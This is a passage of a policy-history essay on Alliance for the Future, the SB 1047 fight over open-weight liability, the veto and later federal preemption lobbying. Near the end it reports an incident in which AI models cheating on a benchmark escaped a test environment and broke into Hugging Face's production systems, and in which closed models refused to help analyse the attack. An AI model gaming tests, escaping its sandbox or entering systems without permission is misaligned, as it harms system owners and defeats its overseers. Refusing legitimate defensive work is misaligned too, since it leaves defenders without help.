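Chau said that if an AI wrote a harmless introductory email and a criminal added a link to malware, the developer could be liable. Liability is very unlikely in such a case, because the damage would have to be catastrophic and significantly harder to cause without the model, and people can write such emails themselves.

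But he had found a real defect in the bill. The duties in the April text applied only to covered models that were not derivatives, so someone who modified an existing model took on none of those duties, however much they changed it. Brookings concedes that under the 16 May version a developer could alter another's model indefinitely without liability ever passing to them, and counts this among the bill's "real problems", which it separates from the misrepresentations.

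After amendments in the summer, the final text provided that anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million became the developer of a new covered model and took over the duties. Below that limit, the legislature plainly intended the original developer to remain responsible, but the clumsily drafted definition of a derivative, read literally, left out fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. Zvi Mowshowitz, a supporter of the bill, nevertheless concluded in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the original developer was responsible for these cheaper fine-tunes.

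Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047, and its largest version illustrates the effect of the changes. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each fragment of text. Meta trained the model, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion fragments. That gives 6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 operations, the figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This is 38 per cent of the bill's threshold. The table compares the model with a hypothetical successor that takes three times as much computing, or 1.14×10^26 operations, and would cost about $114 million at Lee's price.

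| Model | Text of 16 April | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Under the computing limit, but covered if its performance was "similar" to that of a model trained with 10^26 operations | Not covered |
| A fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B | No duties for the fine-tuner; Meta responsible only if the original was covered | No duties for the fine-tuner or Meta |
| The imaginary successor | Covered | Covered |
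| A $200 fine-tune of the successor that removes its refusals | Meta must have reasonable safeguards against critical harm | Meta must take reasonable care to prevent critical harm |
| A fine-tune of the successor with 4×10^25 operations, costing about $40 million | Meta still responsible | The fine-tuner responsible |

Under the April text of SB 1047, Meta would have had some trouble telling whether the bill covered its models. No company had announced a model trained with 10^26 operations, so Meta would have had to guess how well one would perform. The final text removed that uncertainty.

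It did much less about modifications that take little computing. The limit of 3×10^25 operations is nearly four-fifths of the computing used to train Llama 3.1 405B, and hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model uses close to that much. Meta would have remained responsible for almost every fine-tune of a covered Llama model.

Lee thought this might be enough to stop Meta from releasing its largest models. Since Meta cannot prevent others from removing Llama's refusals, a cautious lawyer might advise it not to release the weights. It was also unclear whether Meta could defend itself in court by showing that a model's benefits, such as finding security flaws, outweighed the harm. Lee was writing about the July text, which required "reasonable assurance" of safety. The August amendments replaced this with "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, and excluded harms from information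 that people could readily find elsewhere. Brookings still accepted that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. It added that the bill would make a difference only if existing negligence law did not already lead to the same result.

Writing in From the New World after the veto, Chau compared the rule to punishing a carmaker because a customer had mounted a machine gun on a car and started shooting. He noted that a modifier can add dangerous or even classified data that the original model never contained. The comparison fits that case, because the customer supplies the weapon, but it fits poorly when a fine-tune only removes refusals. The dangerous ability then comes from the original training, and the modification costs little because the developer has already paid for everything else. The bill's supporters had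 this second case in mind, and Chau's comparison doesn't address it.

Other opponents objected that nobody could switch off an open model after strangers had downloaded it, but for most of the bill's life its text did not require that. The April text already limited a "full shutdown" to machines in a person's custody, control or possession. A June amendment created some ambiguity by applying the words "controlled by a developer" to derivatives but not to the original model. The final text applied them to both. Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, which values open models and supported the bill, considered the shutdown rule and the $10 million limit reasonable for a future Llama.

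### The other opponents and the veto

AFTF was a small part of a large opposition. Meta, Google and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) recounts, and Y Combinator organised a letter from more than 130 startup founders. The AI Alliance, a coalition unconnected to AFTF that includes Meta and IBM, made much the same argument as Chau. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reports the AI Alliance's complaint that the bill would penalise companies for opening their models when they have little control over what happens after a download. A16z also organised letters and argued publicly with Wiener. It wrongly claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning whatever the training had cost, an error Brookings attributes to a misreading of the word "developer".

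Many people with no connection to e/acc shared the concern about open weights. Mozilla (2024) sent comments with the open-model groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Fortune (2024) that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable but disliked how Wiener had drafted the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Ion Stoica of Berkeley opposed the bill, while Bengio and Hinton supported it.

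*SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, a page by the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, lists AFTF and a16z among the bill's opponents. In September Chau signed an *Open Letter* asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, along with LeCun, Stoica, two a16z partners and more than 200 others. Verdon also signed, but as head of Extropic, and commented on startups "paralyzed by the regulatory ambiguity". The letter shows that AFTF, a founder of e/acc and people from Andreessen's firm wanted the same result, but so many others signed it that it is weak evidence that they worked together.

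Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He thought it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. According to Fortune (2024), he asked a group led by Li to help devise new guardrails. In his veto message, he also warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as large ones. That is an argument against relying on size, but it could justify regulating more models, which AFTF did not want. Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he did not mention open weights.

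No public evidence shows that AFTF affected his decision. Better-placed opponents had made similar arguments, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and Zoe Lofgren, whose letter for the House Science Committee Democrats raised the weak evidence for catastrophic risk and the possible effect on open-source models. Wiener named the trade association TechNet when he described the opposition at a public meeting covered in Transformer's *Wiener*. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (Aguirre, 2024) blamed "furious lobbying" by AI companies. AFTF may have helped to spread the fear of prison that preceded the removal of the perjury penalty, but Y Combinator made a similar claim to a much larger audience. AFTF announced the result under the title "SB 1047 is Dead, Open Source AI Lives On", crediting opposition from both parties and claiming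 no particular part for itself.

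## From the veto to "human centered acceleration", late 2024 to 2026

After the veto of SB 1047, Alliance for the Future (AFTF) went back to the federal lobbying it was founded for. Its main cause became federal preemption, a national law that would override state laws on AI. Over the next year and a half it parted with its first director and said less and less about open-weight models. By early 2026 it was describing faster AI development as the "pro-human" choice.

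### Chau's departure

Chau was still executive director on 29 January 2025, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Brian Chau* (2025), a podcast episode in which he discussed the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By 16 March 2026 Alliance for the Future listed him among its alumni and named no successor. Neither he nor AFTF seems to have said publicly when he left or why. He may have left by May 2025, when Metzger, the chairman, signed AFTF's letter to the Senate, though chairmen often sign such letters anyway.

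In 2026 Neil Siefring, the senior fellow who had worked in the House, signed on AFTF's behalf. The board did not change. Verdon still sat on it, and AFTF still introduced him as a founder of e/acc, so the group kept its formal tie to the movement after the director who had declined the label left.

Chau later founded Effort News, which uses AI to search financial and legal records for stories. He recalled in Infinite Loops' *How AI is Reinventing Investigative Journalism* that AFTF's founders had kept "AI" out of its name because every organisation with AI in its name was against AI. He said that most of his allies in Washington thought AI needed no regulation because it might add something to GDP but was otherwise uninteresting, while the other camp expected it to change the world and wanted to ban it. If he remembers this correctly, few of AFTF's allies can have been accelerationists, since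 e/acc's followers think AI matters enormously.

He also described how Effort News had identified donors to a European "degrowth" group funded through a Swiss foundation. His team matched the payments to disclosures in the donors' own filings. Individuals who gave to AFTF did not have to make such filings, so this method would not identify them.

### Open source in the 2025 filing

Alliance for the Future (AFTF) made its fullest case for open models in its March 2025 filing on federal AI policy. It defined open-source AI as AI whose weights, code and training mechanisms are all public. Llama would not clearly meet that definition, and neither would the DeepSeek and Qwen models that AFTF used as examples, so in practice it was still talking about open weights. It said companies wanted open-weight models because some have privacy or security needs that commercial providers cannot meet, some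 have to run a model on an isolated device, and some need to save money.

AFTF now added China to its argument, noting that some people already considered it the main supplier of open models. It argued that a model reflects the culture of its country of origin, and that Chinese models answer sensitive questions in ways the Communist Party accepts. It warned that if America restricted open release while other countries allowed it, companies everywhere might build on Chinese models and absorb Chinese narratives from them. AFTF therefore opposed restrictions and wanted agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research arm, to fund research.

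The commercial half of this argument has held up well, but the half about narratives is weaker because people can retrain an open model. A month before the filing, the American company Perplexity had released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors. Most users won't do this, so the default answers still matter. Andreessen had greeted R1 more warmly, calling it "AI's Sputnik moment" but also, because it was open, "a profound gift to the world".

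The Trump administration's AI Action Plan endorsed open models that July. More than 10,000 people and organisations had sent comments, so the plan's agreement with AFTF is poor evidence of the group's influence. AFTF then dropped the subject. The six priorities it gave the White House in October included a single national framework, better access to federal data and faster permits for data centres, but not open models (Alliance for the Future, 2025).

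### Preemption takes over

AFTF explained its idea of preemption most clearly in its *Policy Brief*, an undated paper on the proposed BALANCE AI Act that it probably published after the SB 1047 veto. Under what it called "research-level" preemption, federal law would govern how developers build models, while states could still protect their residents from misuse. People who benefit from an AI system would be responsible for its output. Anything a person made with AI would also count as that person's own speech, so the user would have legal protection for it as well as responsibility.

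This came close to Verdon's proposal on liability. It would also have blocked a state law like SB 1047, sparing companies that release weights, as well as closed laboratories, from state duties over what other people do with their models. But AFTF did not make the argument about open weights in the brief's executive summary, which never mentions open models.

In May 2025 a House committee approved a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. Alliance for the Future's *Why We Need Federal Preemption on AI* praised it as a "temporary" and "targeted" pause on new laws. But the House text would have lasted ten years and also stopped states from enforcing many AI laws they had already passed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium on 1 July.

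In *After Reconciliation*, AFTF called the vote "a serious loss for American innovation". It said that small developers, public interest researchers and nonprofit laboratories would suffer most, because only large firms can afford to follow fifty sets of rules. It added that nobody would expect each state to set its own standards for aviation safety or nuclear research. The comparison is awkward for AFTF, because federal agencies license aircraft and reactors before anyone may use them, and AFTF's manifesto had cited nuclear power as a warning of what regulators do to a technology.

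By September AFTF was asking for some federal rules. *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects* (2025) objected to two California laws and asked the Federal Trade Commission to set a national baseline instead. SB 942 makes large providers of image, video and audio generators label their output and offer a free tool for detecting it. SB 1001 bans undisclosed bots that mislead Californians to sell them something or sway their votes. AFTF argued that companies would follow these rules nationwide because separate products for California would cost too much.

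SB 942 also requires a provider to revoke the licence of anyone it knows to have removed a model's ability to label its output. A company that has published its weights has no practical way to stop someone from using them. AFTF did not mention this rule, though it was a better example of the problem with such laws than either of the complaints AFTF chose.

The coalition letter of January 2026 was milder still. Americans for Prosperity (AFP), a free-market group founded by the Koch brothers, led the effort, and Siefring signed for AFTF. The *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* (2026) asks Congress to override certain state laws for a limited time while it works out a national framework, and says this "is not about leaving AI unregulated". The more than forty signatories include Adam Thierer and Build American AI, an advocacy group tied to a political fund that Andreessen's firm, a16z,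 helped to finance. AFTF wrote in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that the question was how to govern AI, not whether to. Neither the letter nor AFTF's explanation uses open models as an argument for preemption.

In March President Trump published a legislative framework for AI. Alliance for the Future's *AFTF Applauds the National Policy Framework for AI* welcomed it as protection from "real harms, not speculative or imaginary ones", a brief return to the group's earlier tone. Siefring also signed a letter of support, published by Independent Women (2026), that blamed activists for a "fear-based narrative" in state legislatures.

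Members of Congress later drafted a bill along lines AFTF had favoured. AI Central's *Free to Build* describes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bipartisan draft of June 2026 that would bar states from regulating model development for three years but leave them full authority over how models are used. The draft would also put binding requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Over 200 state lawmakers urged Congress to reject the preemption clause. They complained that it would override state laws without a federal framework to replace them, MacKenzie reports in *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*. There is no public evidence that AFTF was involved in the draft.

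### What "human centered" means

AFTF published two more philosophical texts in early 2026. Judging by the order of posts on its home page, both went up after the January letter and before mid-March.

Siefring wrote the longer one, *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence*. He observed that groups sceptical of rapid AI development had begun to call themselves pro-human, and he granted that their worries about dignity, jobs and human agency "deserve to be taken seriously". AFTF had called such people "techno-nihilists" two years before. Siefring then argued that the societies that did most for people were those that adopted new tools and governed them wisely, as with the printing press, electricity and antibiotics. For AI, he pointed to earlier diagnosis from medical scans, expert help for rural patients with no specialist nearby, and tutoring for children whose families could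 never have paid for it. He thought a technology should be judged by whether its net effect expands health, knowledge, productivity and opportunity.

That test is sensible for a tutoring program but harder to apply to a technology that might do great good and also carries a small chance of catastrophe, which is how many of AFTF's opponents see AI. Siefring did not discuss that case, and his historical examples are all technologies that turned out well.

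The shorter text, Alliance for the Future's *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*, consists mostly of five principles, such as "Accelerating discovery benefits humanity". It places "the dignity of the individual squarely at the center". On safeguards, AFTF promised to protect people from misuses "as they arise", through "iterative fixes, sensible guardrails, and evidence-based adjustments". Siefring asked for clear rules, accountability and transparency, and for safeguards where risks are "credible and serious". This is friendlier to regulation than the 2024 manifesto, but no more specific, since AFTF and Siefring named no rule they would accept. AFTF also still wanted to respond to harm rather than prevent it, an approach that suits a service its owner can update but not open weights, which nobody can recall.

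The bigger change was in audience. In 2024 AFTF had written for engineers and startup founders as well as conservatives, quoted Thiel and Andreessen, and asked for donations. The two 2026 texts contain no quotations or requests for money, and congressional staff could have comfortably circulated either one. Siefring wrote about families and communities, and wanted technology to stay "ordered toward human ends", a phrase that would sound familiar to religious conservatives.

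Other groups besides AFTF also claimed the word "pro-human". On 4 March faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations issued the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Hardin (2026) announced it for the Future of Life Institute in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, presenting it as a statement of what a growing movement stood for. The institute had published the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and in October 2025 it organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. For Siefring, being pro-human meant giving people better tools sooner. He may have had some of the Declaration's backers in mind, but he named no group and could have written his essay before the Declaration came out.

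"Human centered acceleration" could be a softened e/acc. AFTF kept the word "acceleration" and one of e/acc's founders, and Siefring defended acceleration against the charge of recklessness. But AFTF wanted people to direct technology toward human purposes, which contradicts the post-humanism of e/acc's founders. Siefring warned that conflicting state laws favour large incumbents, but neither text mentions e/acc or open source, which Verdon had valued as a defence against concentrated power.

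The change is better described as a departure, although AFTF had little doctrine to abandon, because Chau had kept e/acc's views on the meaning of life out of its programme from the start. Andreessen is a closer precedent for the 2026 texts than the e/acc founders, because he had called his techno-capital machine "pro-human" in 2023. The main things AFTF gave up were its early style and the issue on which it had agreed with e/acc most closely.

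### The open-weight debate without AFTF

Meta had retreated as well. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 it launched a new leading model, Muse Spark, without releasing the weights. HPCwire described this as a shift toward proprietary models. LeCun, whom AFTF had quoted on the need for diverse AI, had left Meta by then and took up a role with the AI Alliance. In its 2024 economic argument, AFTF assumed that some company would keep paying to train expensive models and then give them away, but Meta stopped without any law forcing it to.

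Chinese companies kept releasing open-weight models. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July 2026 that these models had significantly narrowed the gap with American AI within a few weeks. *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios, 2026) noted that they had also surged in popularity. AFTF had warned of something like this in March 2025. The administration was divided over how to respond. The White House adviser David Sacks championed open weights, while other officials accused Chinese firms of copying American models.

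American companies feared that Washington would restrict open models in reply, and on 24 July 2026 dozens of them published a joint letter. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of them on release and modified versions are hard to trace. The signatories argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. They asked the government to provide computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and to avoid premature restrictions. They also defended distillation (training one model on another's output). a16z signed, and so did Meta, despite Muse Spark.

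Axios suggests that a company's position tends to depend on how it makes money, since chipmakers such as Nvidia profit from every extra model while closed labs sell access to their own models. This explains Nvidia's position better than those of Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models but signed within days.

Anthropic did not sign the letter and published its own position three days later. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of cyberattacks, biological attacks and authoritarian governments with better AI than America's, and wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He had previously argued that open models become harder to control as they improve.

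Both camps could cite an incident that month. While trying to cheat on a benchmark, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, exploited a previously unknown software flaw and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, the main library of open models. The break-in does not show that open release is more dangerous, since these models were closed, but it does show what a downloadable model of similar ability might do if someone used it for an attack. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, and its staff used open models that they could run themselves. Closed laboratories could partly solve that problem by giving trusted defenders special access, but a victim may not have time to apply for it during an attack.

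More than 270 organisations had signed the industry letter by 3 August. Neither AFTF nor Verdon's company, Extropic, was among them, and AFTF seems to have made no public comment. Most signatories were companies, but nonprofits could also sign, as Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation did. Chau and Verdon had signed the 2024 letter against SB 1047 for AFTF and Extropic, but that letter had far fewer signatories.
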